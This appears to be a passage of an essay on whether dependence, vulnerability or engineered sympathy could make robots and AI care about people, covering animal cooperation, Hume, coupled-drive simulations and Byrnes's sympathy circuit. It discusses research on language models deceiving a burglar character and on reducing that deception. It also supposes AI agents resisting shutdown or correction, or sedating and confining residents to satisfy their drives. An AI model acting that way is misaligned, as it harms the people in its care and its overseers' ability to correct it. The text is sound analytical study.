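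Barclay and colleagues describe a present-day example of the dependence Tomasello has in mind. Among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, women who hunt well give away most of their catch. The women say sharing creates *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of living in a close group. They can then leave their children with a friend and expect her to look after them.

Barclay and colleagues explain the sharing as a signal. A gift shows that the giver has a stake in the recipient if anyone without one would lose more than she gained by giving it. To use invented figures, suppose a woman loses 2.5 by giving away meat that is worth 2 to her friend. If the friend then trusts her and she repays that trust, both gain 1. If she betrays it, she gains 2 and the friend loses 1. A woman with no stake in her friend would betray her, but she would gain less than she lost by giving,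 so she keeps the meat. A woman with a stake of 0.8 gains 0.8 for every 1 her friend gains. She gives because she gets back 3.4, made up of 1.6 from the friend's enjoyment of the meat, 1 from the repaid trust and 0.8 from the friend's gain from that trust. Without the trust she would get back only 1.6 and keep the meat. The wish to be trusted therefore leads her to give more than her stake alone would justify.

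Such a gift can be honest without being kind, because in the model a costly signal doesn't have to benefit the recipient, and even hostile parties can send one. A gift is therefore good evidence of how the giver will behave while her stake lasts, but weaker evidence that she would help without that stake.

### Wax for a bird that people don't need

People who no longer need a partner provide better evidence of care. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, interviewed 80 honey-hunters, most of whom had learnt as boys and now hunted in their spare time. Only 15% relied significantly on selling honey. All 77 who had followed honeyguides said that they left something for the bird. They could give more than one reason:

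| Reason for rewarding the bird | Share of hunters |
|---|---|
| So that it will guide them again | 56% |
| To return its help | 45% |
| To give it wax it can't get by itself | 32% |
| So that it won't lead them to a dangerous animal | 30% |

The most common reason hunters gave for leaving wax was self-interest, but about a third mentioned what the bird needs, which sounds more like sympathy. If they left no wax, 79% expected the bird to retaliate. Two hunters suspected that adults tell boys this to make sure they reward the bird. A custom can protect a partner that people don't much need, whether or not each hunter cares about it. The hunters were also describing their own good conduct, and most of them give up little by leaving wax.

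Dogs are a more familiar case. Many owners pay for the treatment of a dog that has never worked. Their concern may date from when wolves and people hunted together. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022) cites Indigenous reports from North America of people and wolves hunting bison. Wolves may have been better at chasing the bison and people better at killing them, and the hunters left the wolves some meat. Detailed first-hand accounts are lacking, however, and the partnership no longer exists. If concern for dogs did begin with useful work, it now extends to dogs that do none. But owners still benefit from their dogs' company, and people have bred dogs to be appealing, so dogs can't show that dependence is enough to produce care. It is just as hard to separate a dog's affection for its owner from its interest in being fed.

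Little direct evidence shows whether people care more about species they depend on. In *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans*, Lee, Hare and Blossey (2024) developed two questionnaire scales for studying this and tried them on 651 Americans, each of whom answered about one of 15 plants and animals. One scale measured how far people felt that they shared a fate with the species, and the other measured their moral concern for it. The researchers dropped the statement that what is good for the species is good for oneself, because responses to it didn't fit closely enough with the rest. The final shared-fate scale may therefore measure a feeling of closeness more than dependence. The scales were a first step, and the researchers didn't use them to test whether dependence leads to concern.

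Lee and colleagues give wheat as an example of dependence, since farmers who depend on it for their living are more likely to look after it. But farmers can look after wheat without feeling anything for it.

### The laying hen

Farm animals show that mutual dependence doesn't always produce care. A laying hen relies on the farmer for food, warmth and protection from foxes, and the farmer relies on hens for a living, yet many hens live in crowded sheds.

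The stake model can explain much of this. The farmer needs hens, but he can easily replace any one of them, so his stake in each is tiny. His stake is also in their eggs rather than their comfort. Suppose 1,000 hens lay 300 eggs each in a year, and squeezing 300 more hens into the shed reduces this to 270 each. The total still rises from 300,000 eggs to 351,000. If the extra eggs are worth more than the extra feed costs, the farmer gains by making every hen worse off. A farmer who raises chickens for meat is paid only after they are killed.

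The hen also can't respond as wild partners can, because the farmer has locked her in the shed. A client fish can swim away or chase the cleaner, and a honeyguide can stop guiding. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues note that neither the bird nor the hunter can force the other to cooperate.

Some farmers care about their animals, and a shepherd may sit up all night with a ewe whose market value doesn't justify the lost sleep. Mutual dependence may have helped create that bond. But it can't be enough by itself, because people and hens also depend on each other, and many hens live in poor conditions.

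### Creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment

The philosopher David Hume considered a similar case in his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among us that are much weaker than we are in body and mind. However badly we treated them, they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we wouldn't, strictly speaking, be bound by justice. Zagorac calls the passage controversial in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*.

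This follows from his view of justice as a set of conventions, such as respect for property, that people keep because each is better off if everyone does. I leave your harvest alone so that you'll leave mine. Someone who can take what he likes from creatures that can't resist gains nothing by agreeing to such a rule.

One reply is that Hume excludes the creatures from justice for a bad reason. As the philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment*, they are rational, so they can obey rules, give up possessions and resent their low status. They could keep the conventions of justice as well as we could, and lack only the power to insist that we do the same. Someone without that power would seem to need justice more than anyone.

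Hume's defenders can answer that he was explaining how the conventions arise, not claiming that the weak deserve nothing. He does say we must treat them gently. But this protection depends on how the strong feel. If a master stopped feeling kindly towards the creatures, they could appeal to his humanity, which he might ignore, but not to any agreement.

Hume thought that sympathy, as well as fear, restrains the strong. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he observes that animals play with the same teeth and claws they fight with, yet carefully avoid hurting a playmate even when they have nothing to fear from its anger. He took this as evidence that they sense each other's pleasure and pain. A lion that is gentle with a weaker playmate is better evidence of sympathy than a cleaner fish that spares its client, because the client could swim off if hurt.

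### When one side can do without the other

Partnerships between people and wild animals often fade once people have another way to get what they want. Van der Wal and colleagues report that sugar and beekeeping have replaced honeyguides in some places, and that rifles and motorboats made wolves and orcas less useful to hunters. But outsiders did most of the damage to the partnerships that have died out. At Twofold Bay in Australia, where orcas had herded whales towards human whalers in return for a share, European settlers killed two of the orcas and many of the others left.

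When one partner stops cooperating, the other may eventually stop too. According to many anecdotal reports, honeyguides no longer regularly guide people in places where people stopped following them several human generations ago. In other places, the birds still try to guide people who no longer know what the chattering means.

The stake model can be applied to a robot in a care home, though none of this research is about robots. The robot needs people for electricity, spare parts and repairs, and a resident needs the robot to help her out of bed. The home may have only a small stake in that particular robot, since it can buy another. The robot's dependence on people could also shrink if other machines took over the power supply and the repairs. Residents would then be like Hume's creatures, able to resent bad treatment but unable to do much about it.

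If the robot had helped the residents only because its upkeep depended on them, it would have no reason to continue once it no longer needed them. People can keep helping out of fondness or custom after they no longer need to, as with a dog that does no work or a honeyguide in Eswatini. A robot's makers couldn't assume it would have anything similar. A robot that reassessed each morning whether it benefited from helping the residents might stop on the first day it didn't.

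## Artificial agents built to need upkeep and to share each other's deficits

Some researchers want to give robots bodies they have to maintain, and to link each robot's condition to the condition of others. If a care-home resident's trouble registered as the robot's own, the robot wouldn't have to work out whether it benefited from helping her. In simulations, this link does lead agents to help, but the helpers and those they help have had the same kind of body.

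### A machine with something to lose

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) objects that engineers tend to describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. Living things have to maintain homeostasis to survive, and Man and Damasio propose machines that also have to preserve themselves and have soft bodies that can be damaged. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a robot with sensors in its skin that detects a cut and starts a repair.

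A need for repairs gives a robot a reason to look after itself, but not anyone else. Man and Damasio therefore propose two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. The second requires an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and those of others. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), who include Man and Damasio, argue that machines with only cognitive empathy, or a performance of sympathy, will tend towards sociopathic behaviour. They want AI to be both vulnerable and fully empathic.

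Vulnerability gives the machine a condition that can get better or worse, and the link makes someone else's condition part of it. Designers would still have a lot to decide. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable describes a machine that tries to keep variables representing its "health" in balance. Undesired actions upset the balance and good actions restore it. But the designers have to decide which actions are undesired, so this machine's morals would come from them, and its vulnerability would only enforce those morals.

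### Eating the food or passing it on

Yoshida and Man tested the link with simulated agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each agent has an energy level and a set point, which is the level it should stay near. Its drive, D, measures how far it is from the set point. After each step it receives

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

where β is a constant that sets the size of the rewards. Eating when hungry therefore brings a reward, and drifting away from the set point brings a penalty.

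The simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, an agent with High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, and it then stays Low until it gets food. The Possessor can either eat, which makes its own energy High, or pass the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

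A Possessor that responds only to its own drive does best by always eating, because whenever it passes the food it risks being Low at the next step. Yoshida and Man changed this by coupling the two drives:

D = D_possessor + w × D_partner, with w = 0.5

In this task, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. If the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, passing the food lowers the coupled drive by about 1.47. It also has a 10% chance of raising the Possessor's own drive by 2.94, an average increase of 0.29, so passing is now worthwhile.

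Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs of each.

| Condition | Possessor observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards its own | What it learnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mostly when the Partner needed it |

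Runs stayed short in the first two conditions and became long in the other two. Yoshida and Man call observation "cognitive empathy" and coupling "affective empathy". The second label fits only loosely, since they measured help and there's no evidence that a rising drive is unpleasant for the agent.

In the other two tasks, too, only agents with coupling learned to help. In one, the Partner is stuck at the end of a row of five positions, and the Possessor has to bring it food from the far end. In the other, both agents move around an open field and can feed each other, and an agent with very little energy can't move until its partner brings food.

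Coupled agents still favor their own needs. In the row task, the drive is the square of an agent's distance from its set point, β is 100, and a piece of food restores 0.1 of energy. If the Possessor is 0.1 below its set point and the Partner is 0.5 below, eating brings the Possessor a reward of 1 and passing brings 4.5, ignoring the small energy loss at each step. If the Possessor is instead 0.4 below, eating brings 7 and passing still brings 4.5, so it does better to feed itself. The Partner has to be roughly twice as far below its set point as the Possessor before the Possessor gains more from passing.

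### What the agents had a reason to do

The coupled drive gives the Possessor half a unit of reward for every unit by which the Partner's drive falls. Predictably, agents learn to do what they are rewarded for and ignore a need that doesn't affect their reward. The more informative result is that coupled agents helped wastefully until they could also observe the Partner's energy. A care robot with coupling alone might bring a resident water all day because it couldn't observe whether the resident was thirsty.

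Agents without coupling had a possible reason to help each other, because a run ended for both if either starved. In the open field, each would also eventually need the other to rescue it. They still let each other starve, which seems to be evidence against the idea that shared fragility leads to care.

But the test was harsh. Agents earned reward only from changes in their drive, so they probably lost little when a run ended. They also discounted future rewards, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. About once every 2,000 steps, each agent had an accident that left it unable to move, and a rescue that far away counted for almost nothing. Agents that gave future rewards more weight might have learnt to keep each other alive.

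Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a simpler agent that plans by fixed rules and doesn't learn. Again, access to the partner's energy level made no difference without coupling. In a one-step task, the agent starts with 0.55 of its maximum energy and its partner with 0.20. Without coupling it eats, and they end with 0.79 and 0.19. With strong enough coupling it passes the food, and they end with 0.54 and 0.44.

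The agent switched to passing only when its partner's distress counted about 0.91 times as much as its own. In a longer task, where it had to fetch the food and carry it past a hazard, a coupling of 0.25 was enough. But when Sanyal made energy harder to maintain, the agent didn't help at any coupling strength up to 1. Engineers therefore couldn't judge how helpful a robot will be from its coupling strength alone.

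Sanyal argues that coupling differs from a bonus for helping because the partner's distress changes how the agent regulates itself before it plans anything. That difference is real, but the coupling still depends on the designer, since the agent has no concern for its partner until someone connects the two. Sanyal doesn't claim that the agent has empathy.

### Reading a body like one's own

None of these experiments gave the Partner a different kind of body. Yoshida and Man's agents had only one need, energy, and both had the same set point. In two of the tasks the Partner was helpless, but only because of where it was and what it was allowed to do. In the open field, both agents ran the same neural network.

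In the first experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level, which no robot could get from a person. In a later version, described in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) instead gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depends on its energy. The Possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can learn a decoder that works out its energy from its expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression.

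The table shows the average number of steps that runs lasted in the row task. Some cells have two figures because Yoshida and Man tried two ways of letting the Possessor observe the Partner.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observation and coupling | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

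Training clearly helped agents that had both observation and coupling. With coupling alone, the results varied too much to tell whether training helped. Even coupled agents with untrained decoders kept their partners alive much longer than uncoupled agents did, although this didn't happen in the simpler food-sharing task. Yoshida and Man don't have a full explanation.

The decoder works because the same expression means the same thing in both agents. Yoshida and Man say they assume "some level of physiological similarity", and in their simulation both agents turn energy into expression by the same rule. A robot and a person wouldn't share such a rule. Suppose a robot's fans get louder as it overheats and go quiet once it has cooled down, so it learns from its own body that being quiet means being well. If it then met a man with broken ribs who was lying still and breathing as softly as he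 could, it would wrongly conclude that he was fine.

This robot would have an unintended similarity bias. It would read robots of its own model accurately and people badly, so it would help the robots more even if its designers had given both groups the same weight w. The cause would resemble the one Preston and de Waal propose for animals.

Its makers could avoid the problem by training the decoder on people, for example on recordings of patients paired with the patients' own pain ratings. The robot then wouldn't need a similar body to recognise pain, but it would still need a way to weigh a person's pain against its own needs.

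### How much motor heat equals a point of pain

Yoshida and Man could add the two agents' drives together because both agents needed the same thing. A robot that needs charge and cool motors can't directly add its drive to that of a person who needs water and relief from pain. Someone first has to convert all four needs to a common scale. One way is to divide each by the level that counts as an emergency, then square the result.

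| Need | Now | Emergency level | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's charge | 20 points below full | 80 points below full | 0.0625 |
| Robot's motor heat | 10 °C too hot | 40 °C too hot | 0.0625 |
| Person's thirst | 2 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | 0.04 |
| Person's pain | 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | 0.36 |

Suppose w is 0.5, as in the experiments. The robot could turn the person over in bed, which would reduce her pain from 6 to 4 but heat its motors by another 10 °C. Its own drive would rise by 0.19. Hers would fall by 0.20, but only half of that counts, so the total would rise and the robot would not turn her over.

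If the designer had set the emergency level for pain at 5 instead of 10, the same relief would lower the person's drive by 0.80, of which 0.40 counts, and the robot would turn her over. Both bodies and w would be the same as before. The decision depends on how many degrees of motor heat the designer considers equivalent to a point of pain, which facts about motors or nerves can't determine.

The designer also has to choose which needs the robot responds to. If she leaves out thirst, the robot has no reason to bring water, however strongly it responds to pain. People also don't treat every deficit as a problem to fix. A woman fasting for Ramadan is thirsty by choice, and a man relearning to walk after a fall may accept the pain, while a coupled robot would try to stop it by putting him back in bed.

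The robot's drive also depends on its estimate of how badly off the person is, so anything that lowers the estimate lowers the drive. If the robot estimates pain from groans, it could lower the drive equally by turning the person over, sedating her or rolling out of earshot. Engineers could prevent some of these shortcuts, for example by keeping the estimate high until the robot has checked on her again.

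Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal tested partners with different needs. A useful experiment would give an agent one partner that needs energy, as the agent does, and another that needs cooling and shows that need differently. The experimenters could first give the agent both partners' true states, weighted equally, and then make it infer those states from the partners' expressions. If the agent neglected the unlike partner only when it had to infer, the bias would come from misreading that partner rather than from giving it less weight.

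### From a useful partner to one that matters

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* tries to derive care without anyone choosing a value for w. It starts with a mortal agent, meaning one that can enter states it can't recover from. To avoid these states for a long time in an unpredictable world, the agent should keep its options open. The paper measures this as empowerment, or how much the agent's actions can influence the variety of its possible futures.

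When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A hospital robot that can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a wheel jams and it can reach only two, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. If it breaks down permanently, every action leads to the same outcome, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

Other agents can affect this number. If a porter with a key opens eight more rooms to the robot, its empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4, so the robot has a reason to keep the porter healthy. An agent can also come to include a reliable, well-coordinated partner in its model of itself, and it then tries to preserve that partner's options along with its own. The paper calls this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care for others.

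The argument explains why the robot should help the porter, but the reason is the same kind the shepherd has for looking after her working dog. The paper calls such help "instrumentally valuable". The robot would lose that reason if it got its own key. And if partners enter its self-model because they are reliable, a resident with dementia may never enter it, since she is hard to predict and doesn't open doors for the robot. The robot could also make her more predictable by keeping her in her chair.

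The paper replies that agents who restrict others tend to lose out over time, because cooperation gives everyone more possible futures. But it makes this claim about "sufficiently interdependent" settings, and the resident needs the robot much more than the robot needs her. Becoming part of an agent's self also wouldn't fully protect her, since a climber whose arm is trapped under a boulder may cut it off to save his life.

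The best evidence the paper cites is a simulation of an agent and its pet. The agent's only aim was to keep a wide range of actions and states available, yet it gave up some of its own freedom of action so the pet could move around more, without being rewarded for helping. However, this happened when the agent's representation included the pet's states, so the helping depended partly on that design choice, much as it depended on coupling in the other experiments. Having more options is also not always good for the one who gets them, since a toddler has more places to go when the stair gate is open but could fall down the stairs.

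The paper defines embodiment in terms of sensors, moving parts and states from which an agent can't recover, which would cover both a drone and a person. But it doesn't specify whether the two count as "similarly embodied", and it leaves how agents with different embodiment constraints would interact to future work. A robot that knew only that people can break down, as it can, would understand why a resident must not fall down the stairs, but it might not understand why a scald matters if her hand still works.

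A machine with a drive to survive might resist shutdown or correction. The paper acknowledges this danger, but suggests that powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. That comparison leaves out a third option, an agent that cares about people's condition and has little interest in its own survival.

### Spare parts and saved memories

The hope that fragile machines will share human values depends on how fragile they are. The paper measures how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Smashing a jar, for example, is much harder to undo than taking off its lid. Losing a hand is like smashing the jar for a person, but more like taking off the lid for a robot with a spare hand. If the robot also saves its memory every night, it loses only a body and a day's experience even when it is totally destroyed.

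One answer is that the agent's own point of view is what counts. The paper treats a state as terminal if the agent can't get out of it by itself, even if someone else could restore the agent. But the agents are also supposed to build accurate models of themselves and their world, and a robot with an accurate model would know about the backup. Engineers could leave out the backup, but few owners would want a robot that loses everything it has learnt after a fall.

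Ordinary maintenance causes the same problem. According to Science News, a robot that people keep in good condition doesn't need to worry about its own survival, so it doesn't need feelings. A company that maintained its robots well would remove the vulnerability that was supposed to make them care.

A robot that can be repaired would probably still have reason to value a steady power supply, honest reports of its faults, and people who turn up when they say they will. It would be less likely to hold values that depend on permanent loss, such as caution with other people's bodies, grief, and respect for the little time someone may have left. For example, a robot that can wait a few days for a new motor might see no harm in making a 90-year-old wait a few days for her daughter's visit.

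Being easy to repair could also make a robot more helpful, because it would have less to lose. Unlike a firefighter, a robot with a backup would risk an expensive body rather than its life by entering a burning house. When the robot has little to lose, even a small w in the coupled formula can be enough to send it in. It would still need to recognise the person inside, and its designers would have to make her burns count for more than damage to its casing.

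## Whether sympathy built into a machine could be aimed at humans

Engineers could try to copy the instinct that makes people care about each other, instead of building a person's needs into a robot. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how that instinct works in the brain, partly so that engineers could build something similar into an AI with human-level abilities. When he posted a review of his 2022 research, a reader asked whether an AI with a copy of the instinct would care about the right creatures.

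### "Similar to me" or "has a face"

The reader shared the worry that robots would favour their own kind, and based it on how people treat other creatures. People have less empathy for apes than for humans, less still for other mammals, which they farm by the billion, and almost none for microbes. If the human instinct is to be kind in proportion to similarity, designers who copied it into robots would also have to redirect it from similar beings to very different ones, which no human has shown to be possible.

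On this view, people might matter to a powerful AI about as much as microbes matter to people.

Byrnes doubted that the instinct depends on similarity. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, which look, sound and smell different from dogs, and he doubted that dogs really know what they are. He thought people like elephants for their cute faces and the way they move. He guessed that the brainstem runs simple checks on what a person sees and hears. Its face detector, for instance, seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. Engineers could replace such checks with an image classifier trained on anything they like. He thought it would be easy to build an AI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

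The two accounts differ on what the instinct responds to. A rule of caring about whatever is "similar to me" would direct a human's sympathy to humans and a robot's to robots, while a rule of caring about whatever "has two eyes above a mouth" would direct both to the same creatures. It is hard to tell from human behaviour which rule people follow, because the animals most like us also tend to have the most human-like faces. The fall in empathy across the species photographs therefore fits both rules.

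The rats raised by another strain are better evidence against the reader's view, since they didn't seem to choose whom to help by similarity to their own bodies. But they don't fully support Byrnes's view either, because they apparently learnt whom to help from their companions.

Byrnes also worried that an AI might develop adult social emotions only after a great many live conversations with people, which would be slow and expensive. He worried that the emotions might be linked, so that removing envy would damage the others. He thought an AI that felt compassion for microbes or teddy bears would be as serious a problem as one that felt none for people.

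### From a burnt hand to a reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a circuit that could produce sympathy. He starts from the idea that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what feels good or bad but can interpret very little. In his account, the cortex learns about the world but stores what it learns in a form those circuits can't interpret, so something has to connect the two.

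First, innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that she is thinking of a fellow human. Her brain also learns which thoughts tend to accompany the signal, and those thoughts can then switch it on by themselves. So she can react when someone tells her about the burn over the phone.

The signal draws her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, her brain's model of bodily feelings doesn't have to match the input from her body, as it normally does, and it settles on feelings that fit the cook. A predictor that has learnt from her own experience to detect displeasure now detects it in these feelings, and because the signal is on, the innate circuits treat the displeasure as his.

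A friend-or-enemy setting then determines whether his displeasure feels bad or good to her. Finally, her arousal (how alert the encounter makes her) determines how strongly she reacts. Byrnes's example is that people may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react more to the boss's feelings, because more is at stake. Leaving out some complications, the circuit amounts to

reward = friend setting × arousal × how the other person seems to feel

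Suppose, with invented figures, that the cook's pain counts as −5, he is her friend (+1), and her arousal is 0.8. Multiplying these gives her a reward of −4, which is unpleasant. If cold water reduces his pain to −1, her reward rises to −0.8, so she has a reason to fetch some. If she sees him as an enemy (−1), his burn gives her a reward of +4, so she has a reason not to help.

Artificial agents with an adjustable concern for others carry the same risk. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) represents spite as a negative weight on another agent's outcomes. Designers who copied Byrnes's circuit would have to decide what can change the friend setting. He suggests that people drift towards "friend" when good things happen around them, which might explain why the Swiss men warmed to their Balkan helpers. But a robot with that rule might come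 to see a nurse as an enemy if she often had to switch it off.

### Five ways for sympathy to fail

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. "Sympathy Reward" makes people want their friends to be happy, and "Approval Reward" makes them want their friends to think well of them. The other two make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights with them. He lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone who is suffering:

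1. The observer isn't thinking about the person.
2. The observer is thinking about the person, but not as a person. She may be looking at his deformities rather than his face, or see him as an automaton.
3. She sees him as an enemy, so his suffering feels good.
4. She sees him as unimportant, which weakens her sympathy without removing it.
5. She thinks he is fine when he isn't.

Only the first two stop the observer from recognising a fellow human. A robot could recognise every resident of a care home as human and still neglect one it considered unimportant or wrongly believed to be comfortable.

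Some of these failures are motivated. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant, Sympathy Reward also rewards people for looking away, or for persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others would admire it. Anxiety can also hold their attention on the problem, and love or a wish for company may keep them with the friend.

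Sympathy can cause harm even when it is aimed at the right person. For example, it gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually prevents this. If he is right, engineers who copied only sympathy would leave out one of its restraints, which makes his worry about a package of emotions more serious.

This is all a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learnt predictors, but calls the circuit that produces compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the friend setting is. He cites experiments in which rats helped other rats, including the trapped-rat experiment, but accepts that the results could be explained without his circuit, since a rat might simply find another's happy squeaks rewarding.

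The later brain measurements in rats fit the model fairly well, since adult rats seemed to register an outsider's distress without treating him as a friend. But other explanations fit too. Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments could settle the question, because he could easily explain either result. This is a weakness in the theory as it stands, because an experiment can't support a theory that fits either result. He is more hopeful about tracing neurons, for example by finding the brainstem's face detector and following its connections.

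### Prediction without sympathy

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different reason why machines might not care about humans. A human brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch how it will behave, but people can predict each other by putting their own, similar brains into a similar state. Yudkowsky calls this empathy, and it is closest to cognitive empathy. He uses "sympathy" for wincing when someone else winces, which is closer to affective empathy. He thinks evolution could easily add sympathy because the mirroring was already there, and that sympathy helped people look after relatives and keep allies.

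An AI could instead predict people by running a separate model of them, perhaps with quite different algorithms, and keeping the results apart from its own state. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would model humans as complicated machines with buttons to press. It might smile at them if that helped it make paperclips, but their happiness wouldn't make it happy.

Such an AI would have no sympathy for other AIs either. Suppose two identical robots work in a warehouse. One could predict the other perfectly by running a copy of its own software, and so know that the other's motor was about to burn out. But unless something made that prediction matter to it, it would keep stacking boxes. Yudkowsky says the same of unsympathetic aliens, who would treat their own kind no better than they treat us. The robots might still help each other when it served their own goals,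 but they would help any useful partner for the same reason.

This is a good argument that intelligence doesn't automatically bring sympathy, but it doesn't show that engineers can't add sympathy, or that they will avoid the human method of prediction. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, deliberately use an agent as the model for understanding others. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, then used its networks as the starting point for a system that watched a second agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy moved at random. The system learnt to imitate the second agent almost as well as that agent performed, so it had apparently learnt to distinguish the agent with a goal from the decoy.

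The system only infers another agent's goals and doesn't yet give them any weight. Kuhn and colleagues also haven't tested how well it works when the observer and the agent it observes differ more. If it works less well when they do, a robot built this way could have the same similarity bias as one that interprets people's expressions by comparing them with its own.

### Whether empathy comes by default

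Beren Millidge is more hopeful. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that an agent can't experience every situation, so it has to learn to estimate how good or bad a new one is from its resemblance to familiar ones. If it represents "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" in similar ways, it should find the second somewhat bad too, even if its original rewards are entirely selfish.

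On this account, the similarity that matters is between the agent's internal representations, not between bodies. Millidge thinks training on human text could bring an AI's representations of human experience closer to its representations of its own experience, but that running across a data centre, lacking a human-like body and having a mind that can be copied could push them apart. He suggests that engineers might edit the representations so that the AI's sympathy extends to chosen targets.

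Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that similarity alone doesn't make people confuse two things. Tofu and feta look similar, but someone who loves tofu and tries feta soon forms a separate opinion of it. It is also easy to tell whether you or someone else is eating tofu, and your stomach fills only when you are. A baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but she isn't being hugged herself, so her brain corrects the mistake.

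Suppose the sight of someone else's hug starts with a value of 6, and the baby's brain removes 30% of the error each time. After ten such hugs, the value is about 0.2. These figures are invented, but they show why a spillover needs something to maintain it. Byrnes accepts that the representations will keep overlapping and that evolution may have used this overlap to build sympathy. He denies only that the overlap is enough to motivate anyone.

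One commenter replied that being nice to people usually benefits you, especially if you are a child who depends on others, so the habit might last without any special circuit. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once their situation changes. He had learnt as a child that he mustn't drive, but started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. His answer is consistent with the worry that a care-home robot would help residents only while it needs people.

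His objection seems strongest for a machine that keeps learning from its own rewards. If engineers train a model and then stop changing it, nothing corrects a spillover that remains after training, though more training could remove it.

### Making a model treat Bob like itself

Engineers could also create the overlap deliberately. AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap* (2024) proposes training a model to have similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others, while preserving its performance. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tested this on three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024).

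The researchers tested the model with a story in which it and a burglar called Bob both want to steal a valuable object. Bob asks which room the object is in, and they counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with a cheap object instead. They trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one was about the model choosing a room for itself and the other was about Bob. The training made the model's internal activity more similar for the two prompts. They then tested it with new rooms and objects, and with other stories, including a treasure hunt.

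| Model | Deceptive answers to Bob, before training | After | Deceptive answers in the treasure hunt, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect, so the training did more than an instruction could. In the two larger models, the training's effect carried over to a different story. But comparing the training with an instruction doesn't show whether ordinary training on honest answers would have worked as well.

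The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When they and Bob had seen the same object in different places, two of the models always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and the third did so 95% of the time. This distinction matters because a robot that confused a resident's hunger with its own low battery might charge itself instead of helping the resident.

It is less clear that greater overlap made the models honest. In Gemma, the researchers first averaged overlap across one type of layer and found no change. They then found an increase in another type of layer.

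More importantly, the test measures honesty rather than sympathy. Nobody in the story is suffering, and telling a burglar where the valuables are isn't obviously kind. The training may only have taught the models to answer Bob as they would answer themselves.

Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned rewards for luring a second agent into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent with no reason to deceive, even though luring still earned rewards. But here "self" meant that the second agent was out of sight and "other" meant that it was nearby, so reducing the difference between the two would teach the first agent to respond as if it were alone. An agent that ignores its neighbour will neither lure it into a trap nor help it escape.

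Designers could in principle choose the target of a model's sympathy by choosing the training pairs. The existing pairs featured Bob, and the effect extended to a burglar called Oliver, but they could have featured a patient, a cockroach or another AI. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way gives up anything for the target it has learnt to represent like itself. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method depends on first finding where a model represents itself and others.

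Byrnes's objection to empathy by default doesn't rule out the method, because the training creates the overlap on purpose. But his objection suggests that overlap alone may produce understanding without concern, and that later rewards could undo any concern it produces.

### What a wrong target would cost

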